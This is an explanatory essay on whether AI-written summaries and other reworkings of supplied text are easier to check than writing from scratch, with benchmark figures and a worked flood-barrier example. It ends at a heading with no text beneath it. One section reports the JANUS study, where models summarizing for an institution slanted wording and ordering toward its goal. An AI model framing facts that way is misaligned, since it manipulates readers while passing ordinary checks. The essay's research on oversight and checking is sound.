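# Transformation Tasks versus Open Generation as a Basis for Checkable Delegation

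## What the distinction is and what is claimed for it

A person can ask a language model to rework material they already have, or to supply the material as well. For example, they may attach a 20-page report on a city's flood defences and ask for a summary, or ask the model to write a report on the subject without giving it a source. Either reply could be two pages of clean prose containing the sentence "The pumping station failed twice in 2019". The person can check that sentence in the summary against the attached pages, but to check it in the report they have to look elsewhere, such as in council minutes or old newspapers.

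In a transformation task, such as summarizing a document, translating a letter or turning meeting notes into a table, material the user supplies should determine the output. In open generation, such as writing a report from scratch, the model supplies the content from its training. Users are commonly advised to prefer transformation tasks, on the grounds that models make fewer errors at them and a person can check the result against the input.

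The boundary between the two is blurry. *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) places tasks on a range by how much outside knowledge they need, with copying text at one end and literature review, which has to connect new findings to background knowledge, near the other. Many everyday requests fall in between. For example, a summary of the flood report for schoolchildren has to explain what a culvert is, and if the report doesn't, the explanation comes from the model's training.

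### How a model uses its training and the text in front of it

A language model is a function that takes a string of tokens, chunks of text that average about three quarters of an English word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The system picks one, adds it to the string and runs the function again. Billions of numbers, called weights, determine how the function behaves. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) describes two stages of training that set these weights. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In the second, further training makes good responses more likely, for instance by rewarding answers that a grading model scores highly.

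Training knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, without a document or search. The context is the text available to the model when it answers, including the user's instruction and any attached file. Supplying a file does not change the weights. The model converts the text into internal states (in the usual design, lists of numbers called key and value vectors) and keeps them available while it writes its answer. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls these states activation memory, to distinguish them from the parametric memory in the weights.

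So when a summary has reached "The pumping station failed", the states that encode page 11 can raise the probability of "twice". The weights, shaped by many other texts about pumping stations, affect the same probability. The model does not switch off its training knowledge when it receives a document, and it hardly could, since the same weights carry the grammar and word meanings it needs to process the document. Both kinds of output are equally fluent because the same next-word step produces them, and a word that page 11 made likely looks no different from a word that only the training made likely.

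The two influences can conflict. In *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, Augenstein (2026) points to studies indicating that models often ignore supplied text that contradicts what they learned in training. Sun and colleagues asked how far this depends on the task. They found questions that a model answered the same way however they were phrased, prepared passages that contradicted those answers, and gave the model the same passages with different instructions. The contradiction made little difference when the model only had to copy out a sentence, but accuracy fell when it had to paraphrase or draw an inference, even though it was told to rely on the passage alone. The assumption that a model is only reworking the supplied text is therefore safer for extraction than for summary.

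### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness and factuality are separate properties. An output is faithful if it agrees with the supplied material, whether or not that material is true, and factual if it agrees with the world.

An output can be faithful to its source and still be false. One test passage in *Task Matters* attributes the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, to a dance party that a witch held among tiny aliens. A model that extracts this explanation on request has done the task correctly. Similarly, if the flood report gives the wrong cost for a barrier and the summary repeats it, comparing the two will not reveal the error.

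For the reverse case, true and unfaithful, there is an example from the older summarization literature. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never says which year the election falls in. One system's summary put it in 2016, which is right, and which must have come from training. Somebody holding only the article can see that the year is missing from it, and cannot see that the year is correct. (The same summary called the candidate "Zac Goldwin". No such Conservative MP existed, so there the text was neither faithful nor true.)

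This paper gave the field a distinction between errors that distort a source and errors that add to it. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document. For example, another summary of the article called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", though the article mentions him only as the likely Labour rival. An extrinsic hallucination adds something the document does not contain, like the year. Trained annotators marked both kinds in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The systems they judged are long obsolete, but the two terms are still in use.

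Maynez and colleagues held that a summary may add true background if that makes it better, though they conceded that researchers had reached no consensus on this. The journalist's own summary of the Goldsmith article also added "2016". Allowing such additions seems right as a view of good writing, but it makes the output harder to check, because no one can verify them from the input alone.

"Hallucination" thus has two senses. In a faithfulness test it means a statement that the supplied material does not support, and in a factuality test it means one that facts about the world do not support. The year 2016 is a hallucination only in the first sense. Other work uses the terms more loosely. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from Google, uses "factuality" for both, but distinguishes factuality relative to a given context from factuality relative to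 world knowledge. It scores the two on different tests because a model that summarizes a document very well may do badly on factual questions from memory, and vice versa.

### Where the advice comes from

Two groups came to roughly the same preference for different reasons, and one was practitioners. Four months after ChatGPT appeared, Simon Willison (2023) argued in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”* that it was a mistake to use such models as search engines. He quoted the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web, which keeps the general picture but loses the exact detail. He also noted that one small model of the time fitted into 3.9 gigabytes, which is evidently too little space to hold the answer to every question. He recommended pasting the relevant facts into the prompt and using the model for what it does best, manipulating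 language.

Willison's list of suitable jobs begins with summarizing, answering questions about given paragraphs, extracting facts and rewording, then adds a thesaurus, a rap battle and a script for a fundraising video. The last three show that his category is wider than transformation. They are language tasks, but no input determines the right output, so there is nothing to check a rap battle against. The tasks that suit a model's skill with words are therefore not the same as the tasks whose results a person can check, though both groups include summaries and rewrites.

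The calculator analogy also drew objections, which Willison recorded on the same page. Andy Baio observed that a language model's reply varies from run to run, unlike a calculator's. Anthony Bucci added that a chatbot lacks a calculator's well-defined uses and well-understood behaviour. The analogy is also an awkward basis for an argument about checking, because hardly anybody checks a calculator. Willison did not conclude that models need no checking. He warned that they still invent things when given the facts, and had caught both Bing and Bard doing it. Those products used retrieval, in which the system searches for documents and puts them in the context before the model writes, but they had added made-up details to text that should have come entirely from the search results.

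The other group worked on oversight, the problem of keeping AI systems under effective human control. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed training systems on people's judgments of outcomes. A user gives feedback on what a system does, a separate model learns to predict that feedback, and the system is trained using the predictions. For this to work on tasks the user could not do, judging an outcome has to be easier than producing it. The paper explicitly assumes this, but only for "many tasks". "Easier" might mean less labour or fewer insights, or something closer to computer science's formal measures of difficulty.

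Leike and colleagues also make an exception for bare "yes" or "no" answers, because judging one can mean answering the question again. They expected the assumption to hold if the user also asks for an explanation. The exception matters here because many questions about supplied documents have yes-or-no answers. If a tenant asks whether a lease allows subletting, checking a plain "no" means reading the whole lease. A "no" that quotes the relevant clause is much easier to judge, though another clause might still qualify it.

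The preference for transformation tasks can be understood as a guess about where the 2018 assumption holds, although the assumption is not specifically about supplied material. The guess is that judging should take little effort when the evidence for the judgment comes with the request.

### How common such requests are

People already often use chatbots this way. Chatterji and colleagues, a group of OpenAI researchers and academic economists, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 and used a language model to sort the messages by topic. About two thirds of the messages in the Writing group asked ChatGPT to modify text the user had provided, and the rest asked for new text. Writing made up about 40 percent of work-related messages in mid-2025 and 24 percent of all messages. If the two-thirds share held then, roughly one in six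 of all messages asked for reworked text.

That figure is a rough guide to transformation in the strict sense. The two thirds combine three categories: editing or critiquing, translation, and "argument or summary generation". A critique goes beyond what the text determines, and an argument may need much outside material. The figure may also miss some transformation work, such as pulling dates from a document into a spreadsheet, which need not count as Writing. The sample covers only consumer accounts, not companies' own subscriptions.

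As a share of messages, though, writing fell from 36 percent in July 2024 to 24 percent a year later, while requests for information rose from 14 to 24 percent. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) puts the number of users above one billion and reports that requests to carry out a task or produce something are more than twice as common in work use as in other use. That category combines editing with coding and analysis, so the higher rate at work could reflect more open generation as easily as more transformation.

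### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for preferring transformation tasks runs as follows.

1. Models err less on supplied material than when they write from training knowledge.
2. A person can check such outputs from the input, at a cost below that of doing the work.
3. People, or programs on their behalf, make these checks, and the checks catch the errors.
4. Enough valuable work can take this form, even as models take on longer jobs.

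Premise 1 is enough for someone who only wants fewer mistakes, but it is harder to establish than it looks. Error rates for summaries usually count departures from the source, while those for open generation count factual errors. A summary that faithfully repeats the report's wrong cost figure is therefore scored as correct.

Premise 2 is that the outputs are input-checkable, meaning that a person can judge them from the input and the instruction alone. Whether this holds depends on the task and on what could have gone wrong in it. In a support check, a person goes through the output and checks that the input backs each claim, which is a modest job for a two-page summary. A coverage check requires going through the input to see whether everything that matters has reached the output. For the flood report, that means reading the 20 pages, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

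Premise 3 is about behaviour, and premise 1 may make it less likely to hold. If errors in summaries are rare, a person who checks consistently will mostly find nothing and have less and less reason to keep checking. If people stop, they lose the protection, however easy the check is.

The value of the other three premises depends on premise 4, and recent usage data gives some reason to doubt it. Anthropic (2026), in its June report on how people use its Claude models, rated conversations from 1 to 5 by how much of the decision-making was left to the model. Translations scored among the lowest, since the source text largely determines the answer, and apps, games and presentations scored among the highest. The kinds of output that left the most to the model also tended to use the most computation, and computation rose with the wages of the occupations that usually do the work. The relationship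 is noisy, but it suggests that a good part of the valuable work lies toward the open end of the range.

How people delegate is also changing. Anthropic reports that its sessions increasingly consist of long jobs for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out many steps with little human input. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in its chat products took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session that produced a blog post in Claude Code, its programming agent, contained a single human prompt. An agent may well summarize files and edit documents along the way, and each of those steps might be input-checkable on its own, but the person who typed the prompt may never look at the inputs.

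## When an output can be checked against its input

An output is input-checkable if a person can judge whether it is correct using only the input and the instruction. A list of all the dates in a contract is input-checkable, but a list of its unusual clauses is not, because what counts as unusual depends on other contracts.

No one can check an output strictly "from the input alone", since a checker must at least know the language, and it matters how much other knowledge the checker may use. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a source supports a claim if a "generic hearer" would, with a chosen level of confidence, agree to the claim when it is prefaced with "According to the source". In one of its harder examples, the source lists the running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) and the claim is that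 the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. Besides adding the times, the hearer has to know that those three films make up the trilogy.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, drew the line more exactly. Let *D* be the document and *E* be knowledge of the world, leaving out knowledge of the language, which counts as part of reading *D*. Write *D* ⊨ *s* for "*D* logically implies the sentence *s*". Then *s* is

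- explicitly supported if *D* ⊨ *s* and every event, relation and state in *s* has an equivalent in *D*;
- implicitly supported if *D* ⊨ *s* but *D* contains no such equivalent for some part of *s*;
- out-dependent if *D* alone does not imply *s*, but *D* and *E* together do.

For example, an article mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a model's summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would read that as a paraphrase, but anyone else has to look up what a green jacket is. When Ding and colleagues sorted 2,044 sentences from model-written summaries, 61 percent were explicitly supported, 13 percent implicitly supported and about 9 percent out-dependent. A checker who has only the document cannot tell an out-dependent sentence, like the year added to the Goldsmith summary, from a plausible invention. Rejecting both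 gives a clear verdict but loses some true and useful sentences.

### Support and coverage

A correct transformation has to satisfy two conditions. With *S* for the output and *I* for the instruction, they are:

- **Support:** *D* ⊨ *s* for every claim *s* in *S*.
- **Coverage:** *S* ⊨ *f* for every fact *f* in *M*(*D*, *I*), the set of facts in *D* that the instruction requires the output to keep.

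The support check tests the first condition, working from output to input, and the coverage check tests the second, working from input to output.

Coverage is hard to check because few instructions determine *M*. "Summarize this report" leaves the model to decide what matters, and the checker may decide differently. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for AI-written notes of medical consultations that required grading how much each missing fact mattered. Two leading models grading the same details agreed hardly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). With a written rubric, two graders reached 0.66. The models and the set of details also changed, so the rubric may not explain the whole difference, but the result supports telling the model what to include. An instruction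 such as "Summarize the report, including every equipment failure and every cost" gives a checker specific items to look for.

### A worked example

Suppose a councillor has to decide whether a flood barrier is ready for use, and asks a model to summarize this passage for that purpose:

> The council tested the Marl Quay flood barrier in March. The barrier closed in nine minutes, against a target of twelve. One of its two backup generators failed to start. Engineers expect the barrier to hold back any tide of up to four metres. The council plans to bring it into service in October.

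The model returns three sentences:

> In a March test, the Marl Quay flood barrier closed in nine minutes, three minutes faster than its target. Engineers expect it to hold back any tide. The council plans to bring it into service in October, after a second test.

The support check starts with the summary. The March test, the nine minutes and the October date are all in the passage. "Three minutes faster than its target" is not stated there, but it follows from the nine-minute result and the twelve-minute target, so it is implicitly supported. The second test has no basis in the passage, so the check flags it as invented.

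The support check also reveals the dropped qualifier if the checker reads the whole matching sentence. The engineers limited their expectation to tides of up to four metres, but the summary extends it to all tides. A checker who only looks for a sentence about engineers and tides will miss the difference.

Even a careful support check will miss the generator, because the summary doesn't mention it. Someone could correct every claim in the summary and the councillor would still not learn that half the backup power had failed. To find the omission, the checker has to go through the passage and look for the content of each sentence in the summary, where the third sentence's is missing. This coverage check also catches the four-metre limit, which the summary lacks, but it cannot find the invented second test, because nothing in the passage corresponds to it.

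Leaving out the generator is an error only because of what the councillor wanted to know. If a resident had asked when the barrier would open, the model would have been right to omit it.

### How the work grows

With five sentences, a checker can read everything. Suppose instead that the source is a 20-page report containing 400 statements, and the summary still makes six claims. The support check takes six searches, while the coverage check requires deciding whether each of the 400 statements matters and, if so, whether it is in the summary. A report twice as long would have 800 statements to check, but the support check would still take six searches. Checking a short summary of a long document for omissions therefore takes much longer than checking it for invented claims.

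The searches do get longer as the report grows. Ding and colleagues found that locating the evidence was the most time-consuming part of their annotation, and they built a tool that highlighted likely passages. Invented claims take the longest to look up. The checker can stop searching for a genuine claim on finding the passage that supports it, but has to rule out all 20 pages to establish that the second barrier test isn't there. Page references save most of this time. If the cited page does not support the claim, the checker can send the summary back without reading the other 19.

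Language models used as checkers also find additions more easily than omissions. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers removed, and asked what was missing. The best model of mid-2025 averaged 71 percent on a score that penalizes both missed items and false alarms. When asked to find stray lines inserted into poems and code instead, all three models tested scored at least 86 percent. Fu and colleagues suspect the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its context, because a gap contains no text to attend to.

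Fox and colleagues partly overcame this by having a model first list the facts in the consultation and then look for each one in the note, which turns the coverage check into a series of lookups. People may not share the weakness, since physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught omissions about as often as they caught outright errors.

### Tasks in order

The table orders tasks by what the checker has to do. It starts with tasks such as copying, where the input completely determines the output, and ends with tasks where the input only limits what the output can be. Sun and colleagues also start their range with copying, but they order tasks by how much outside knowledge the model needs.

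| Task | Support check | Coverage check | What the input leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim copying | Compare the two texts with a program | The same comparison | Nothing |
| Field extraction | Look up each value | Search the input for values the output lacks | Borderline cases of the field |
| Format conversion | Trace each entry back to the input | Count the entries, or convert back and compare | Little, if both formats can hold the same information |
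| Translation | Read each sentence beside its original | The same reading | Tone, idiom, words without an equivalent |
| Summary | Find a passage for each claim | Read the whole input and decide what matters | What matters, unless the instruction settles it |
| Synthesis of several documents | Find the right document and passage for each claim | Read every document | Which document to believe when they conflict |
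| Advice based on a document | Check the facts that the advice relies on | Look for facts that would change the advice | The person's aims and circumstances, and the rest of the world |

Checking becomes much harder between translation and summary. Copying, conversion and translation should preserve everything in the input, so any gap is an error, and a checker can often find it by counting. A good summary leaves out most of its input, so the checker has to judge which omissions are right. A translation takes longer to check than a single claim in a summary, but someone who reads both languages can do both checks in one pass because the two texts follow the same order.

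In extraction, a blank field amounts to a claim that the input contains no such value. Confirming this means searching the whole document, just as the tenant in the lease example had to do to check a "no".

When the input is several documents, some claims have no single passage that supports them. To check "Most of the surveys found a rise", the checker has to open every survey and count. When the output is advice, the input can support the premises without supporting the conclusion. For example, a lease can show that the notice period is two months, but not that two months will suit this tenant.

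### Transformations that the two checks do not settle

A support check does not catch errors in the source itself, such as the flood report's wrong cost for a barrier. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave the quality of the source to other measures. Whether this matters depends on what the user wanted. If the question is "What does the report give as the cost?", a sentence repeating the wrong cost is correct and can be checked against the report. If the question is "What did the barrier cost?", the same sentence is wrong, and checking it against the report won't reveal the error. People easily confuse the two questions when they ask for a summary and then use it as information about the world.

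Inferences are harder to classify. Ding and colleagues discuss an article reporting that Eugene, Oregon, won the right to host the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process, as Osaka had for 2007. The article implicitly supports a summary that says Eugene's case was not the first, and a checker can see why in a moment. Other valid inferences take much longer to check. Confirming that costs rose in every quarter but one may require adding up a year of invoices. But many sentences that look like inferences go beyond what the source implies. The failed generator makes "the barrier is not ready" a reasonable opinion, but nothing in the passage rules out that the council is satisfied with one generator.

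Whether an output can be checked against its input also depends on who is checking. A bilingual colleague can check a Spanish translation of a letter against the English original, but a requester who can't read Spanish may be unable to tell whether the translation adds, changes or omits anything. Even people who know some of the language may give too much weight to style. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025) cites evidence that clumsy wording lowers users' trust in a translation more than errors of meaning do.

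The usual workaround is back-translation, in which a system translates the result back into the user's language for comparison. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on manuals for farm machinery, reviews how well this works. In early research, a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" came back perfect, because the backward translation can recover the original meaning and so hide the mistake. In a study of 52 users, back-translation made people more confident without improving their translations. But physicians caught a critical error in a medication instruction more often with a back-translation than with an automatic quality estimate. Among several aids offered to English speakers deciding whether to share a Spanish translation, back-translation improved their decisions most. *AskQE* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in translations, and GPT-4 judged that 87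 to 90 percent of them, depending on the type of error, were still visible after back-translation. Back-translation is a useful screen, but a clean result is weak evidence that a dosage instruction was translated correctly, and a single missed error there could do harm.

A summary can also pass both checks and still mislead. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, attributes this to the difference between what a text logically implies and what a reader infers from it. Sometimes the fault is an omission. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) points out that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading. A good coverage check would catch that loss. Slanted emphasis is harder to catch because nothing need be missing.

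*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested this with 160 invented decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favour and three against. A model wrote one summary under a neutral instruction and another on behalf of an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more people signing up. The study compared which facts each summary included, how much space it gave them, what order it put them in, whether it kept the numbers, and how its wording slanted them.

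Across 12 model configurations, the institution's goal had almost no effect on which facts appeared. With GPT-5.4, the average balance between favourable and unfavourable facts did not change. But wording shifted toward the institution's goal in every configuration, as when a maximum cost of $8,900 is described as "just $8,900", and favourable facts tended to appear earlier. A support check would find the $8,900 figure in the source and a coverage check would find it in the summary, so neither would reveal the slant. To see it, a reader has to form an impression from all six facts and compare it with the impression the summary gives. That uses only the input, so the output is still input-checkable in principle. But the comparison is not sentence by sentence, and two readers may well disagree about the result.

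It can also be hard to tell whether a summary is slanted or simply unsupported. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) describe an article about a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in South African burgers and sausages. One system's summary described "a growing scandal" over meat products. They treat this as framing that can be compatible with the facts, but a strict checker could fairly ask which sentence of the article shows that the scandal was growing.

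### Open generation that needs no source

Some of the most checkable work doesn't start from a document. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome, as a property of the task. It rates mathematical proofs and formally verified code as highly verifiable and open-ended research as much less so. The 11 task characteristics it lists don't include whether the user supplied the material.

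Proof assistants such as Lean make proofs checkable. A mathematician or a model writes a theorem's statement and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows. When a model writes the proof, the task is open generation because the model supplies the argument, but nobody has to consult a source or even understand the proof to check it. If the instruction is a formal statement to prove, the proof is input-checkable, because the instruction alone contains the standard for judging it.

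A person still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the code as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

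The post applies the same question to the 722 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45 percent of which came with Lean code. For around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary in the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and the code does prove what it states. But a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would think the check covered more than it does.

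Lean removes the need to check a proof by hand, however long it is, but someone still has to compare the Lean statement with the one in the paper. This comparison checks a transformation from mathematical prose into code, and a missing main theorem is a failure of coverage. The comparison can be long, because the formal statement of a theorem may depend on many definitions. For the classification of finite simple groups, the essential definitions take about 5,600 lines.

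Tests do something similar for ordinary code, but their guarantee is weaker because they cover only the cases somebody chose. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a C compression library, into Lean. The new version passed the test suite, and the AI then proved it correct for every possible input. Although the conversion was a transformation with a complete source, comparing the two programs side by side would have been a poor way to check it compared with the tests and the proof.

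### Is checking easier than producing?

The case for transformation tasks draws on a broader belief that judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues assumed in 2018 that this holds for many tasks, and Jan Leike made it a general principle in a later talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. His example was a large codebase written by a model. People are bad at finding subtle bugs in it, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

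In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* (2025), Jason Wei argues that only some tasks are easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, but adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier, as an answer key does for a mathematics competition or a good set of test cases does for a programming exercise.

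The principle that checking an output is easier than producing it does not hold for every task. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since it can print one word and stop, but a standard result in computer science is that no algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it halts. The intuition that checking is easier comes largely from problems in the class NP, which are roughly those whose solutions are easy to verify. For the hardest of these, finding a solution is widely believed to be much harder than checking one, but this is little evidence about problems outside NP.

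John Wentworth and Paul Christiano are both alignment researchers. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth takes Christiano to believe that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth disagrees, but writes that delegation would be fundamentally viable if this were true.

A good reply to the halting example is that a person who delegates does not have to judge every possible program. They can ask for a program that obviously halts, or for one with a proof that it halts, and return anything they cannot follow. This works less well against someone trying to slip a bad program past them. It also leaves a problem for honest work, because confirming that a reported bug is real is easy but does not show that no other bugs remain.

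Checking whether a document supports a claim in its summary is easier than writing the summary. Summarizing a 20-page document requires reading all of it, but one passage is enough to support a claim, and with a page reference the checker may need to read only that page. This is much less true of an essay written from training knowledge, because the checker has to find a source and decide whether to trust it, rather than search a document already supplied.

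The objection largely holds for coverage. No single passage can show that a summary has left out nothing important. The checker has to read the input and decide what matters, which is most of the work of writing the summary. This is still far easier than the halting problem, because a checker can finish reading 20 pages. It is closer to Wei's example of a 900-digit sum, which takes about as much work to check as to compute.

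The supplied document therefore determines what the summary may contain, but not what it must contain. A list of required facts would settle that, and a user who knows in advance what they need can write one without reading the document. For 50 inspection reports, the list might consist of the costs, deadlines and equipment failures in each. The user can also use a second model to look for omissions. They can confirm a specific finding in seconds, such as a failed generator that is mentioned on page 14 but missing from the summary. If the model finds nothing, that is only modest reassurance, because models often miss omissions.

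## Error rates with and without supplied material

Premise 1 is that models make fewer errors when they rework supplied material than when they write from training knowledge. Few of the published error rates that seem relevant test this, because most benchmarks are designed to rank models on one kind of task. A summary benchmark and a trivia benchmark may count different things as errors and treat refusals differently. To tell whether a figure supports the premise, a reader has to know what the model was given and what counted as an error.

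### Fifteen models with and without a document

Among benchmarks, the FACTS suite comes closest to a direct comparison, because Cheng and colleagues scored the same 15 models with and without a document. In the Grounding test, a model gets a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to rely only on the document. Two other language models then judge the response. One unsupported claim fails the whole response, however long it is. A response also fails if it avoids the request. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell might reply only that the company faced challenges, which almost any annual report would support but which doesn't explain the fall.

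The Parametric test consists of 2,104 short questions that models must answer from training knowledge, such as the boiling point of triphosgene or who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. Wikipedia contains every answer, so the models have presumably seen them in training. Cheng and colleagues started from subjects that many users ask about, picked the least frequent ones, and kept only the questions that five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) all got wrong.

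In the Search test, every model uses the same search engine to answer 1,884 questions. Most questions take several steps, such as finding the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos*.

The table gives the December 2025 results in percent. For the Parametric test, the share of wrong answers is 100 minus the shares of right answers and refusals.

| Model | Grounding: passed | Parametric: right | Parametric: wrong | Search: right |
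|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 | 22.2 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 | 34.9 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 | 31.0 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 33.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 | 41.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 | 55.5 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6 | 51.5 | 44.7 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 | 64.3 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 45.5 | 62.4 |
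| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 61.8 | 29.0 | 39.8 | 74.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8 | 33.2 | 36.9 | 65.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3 | 16.0 | 16.4 | 67.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1 | 20.4 | 34.6 | 66.3 |
| o4-mini | 29.3 | 20.5 | 69.1 | 66.2 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1 | 15.8 | 69.9 | 67.3 |

Eleven of the 15 models had higher accuracy with a document than from memory. Claude 4.5 Opus, for example, passed 62.1 percent of the Grounding prompts and answered 30.6 percent of the Parametric questions correctly. The exceptions were Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4, o3 and GPT-4.1.

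Accuracy counts a refusal as a failure, though, and premise 1 is about errors. GPT-5 mini got 16 percent of the Parametric questions right, but it declined to answer two thirds of them and was wrong on 16 percent. It failed 42 percent of the Grounding prompts. If one compares failed Grounding responses with wrong Parametric answers, only six of the 15 models do better with the document. Some of these differences are within the margin of error, and some Grounding failures are evasions, not false statements. Even so, the same table can support either side of the argument, depending on how one counts refusals.

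Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with people on 320 responses. Of the responses that people considered grounded, one judge accepted 83 percent and the other 73 percent. If those rates held for every model, a model whose responses were all grounded would score about 78, the average of the two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2 would be close to the maximum. The judges also accepted some responses that people had rejected. A Grounding score of 69 therefore doesn't mean that 31 percent of responses contain something the document doesn't support.

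The choice of questions also biases the comparison in favour of the premise. The Parametric questions had to pass a filter for difficulty, while the instructions for writing Grounding prompts excluded requests that needed expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. Easier trivia would have raised the Parametric scores without making any model better at recall.

### Thirty-seven models in Hong Kong

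Jiang, Lu and colleagues, in *Beware AI's Tall Tales*, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese and scored each for "factual" and "faithful" hallucination. All 37 did better on the faithful score, according to the ranking in HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models* (2025). GPT-5 in its thinking mode scored 100 on faithful items and 72 on factual ones. Grok 4 had the narrowest gap, with scores of 80 and 71.

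The test items make the result of 37 out of 37 less decisive than it looks. The faithful half includes questions about a supplied passage, such as whether a statement about ancient gold and silverware matches the text. But it also includes tests of obedience, such as writing a short essay in which the word "trees" appears exactly three times, which is open generation with a counting rule. On the factual side, HKU Business School included prompts with false premises, such as a user complaining about the iPhone they had in 2000, seven years before the first one was released. A model can accept that premise even if it can give the correct release date.

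OpenAI's o3 scored 100 for faithfulness in the Hong Kong ranking but 36.2 on FACTS Grounding. It is much easier to judge one statement against a passage without error than to write a long response in which every claim is supported. Every faithfulness score in the Hong Kong ranking is a multiple of four, which would fit a test of only 25 items. The gap between error rates with and without supplied material runs in the same direction across the 37 models, which is some evidence for premise 1, but its size doesn't carry over to summaries or reports.

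### Late-2026 standings

Newer models recall much more. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark that this model-testing company revised in October 2026, asks factual questions in business, law, health, software and other fields. It produces three figures for each model:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.
- The net score rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals, on a scale from −100 to 100.
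- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of answers that were not correct, a group that also contains partial answers and refusals.

Claude Fable 5.2 leads on accuracy with 79 percent and on the net score with 67. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, the model gets about 12 percent of all questions wrong. That leaves about 9 percent unanswered or partly answered, so its hallucination rate is about 57 percent (12 out of 21).

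Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4 percent, measured over only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Its wrong answers therefore make up at most 4 percent of all questions, or about 2 percent if it got half of them right. Fable's rate of 57 percent is about fourteen times as high, partly because Fable gets so much right that few questions are left in the denominator, and most of those are ones it got wrong. A model can also have a low rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third-lowest rate at 8 percent, and a model that never answered anything would have a rate of zero.

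Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting hallucinations, publishes a widely used ranking of how often models hallucinate when summarizing supplied text. Each model summarizes more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, and Vectara's own checking program scores each summary from 0 to 1. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5, excluding articles the model declined to summarize.

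When Vectara launched this version of the board in late 2025, just after the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the checker flagged 13.6 percent of that model's summaries. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. The lowest rate was 3.3 percent, for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, so better reasoning did not mean more faithful summaries. Rates were higher for longer articles and for harder ones. The harder half of the set includes passages like a reference manual's explanation of which pins on a chip determine how it starts up.

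The figures of 13.6 percent of summaries and 12 percent of questions do not show that summarizing is at least as risky as recall. They are for different models, though that is the smaller problem with comparing them.

### Claims, answers and whole documents

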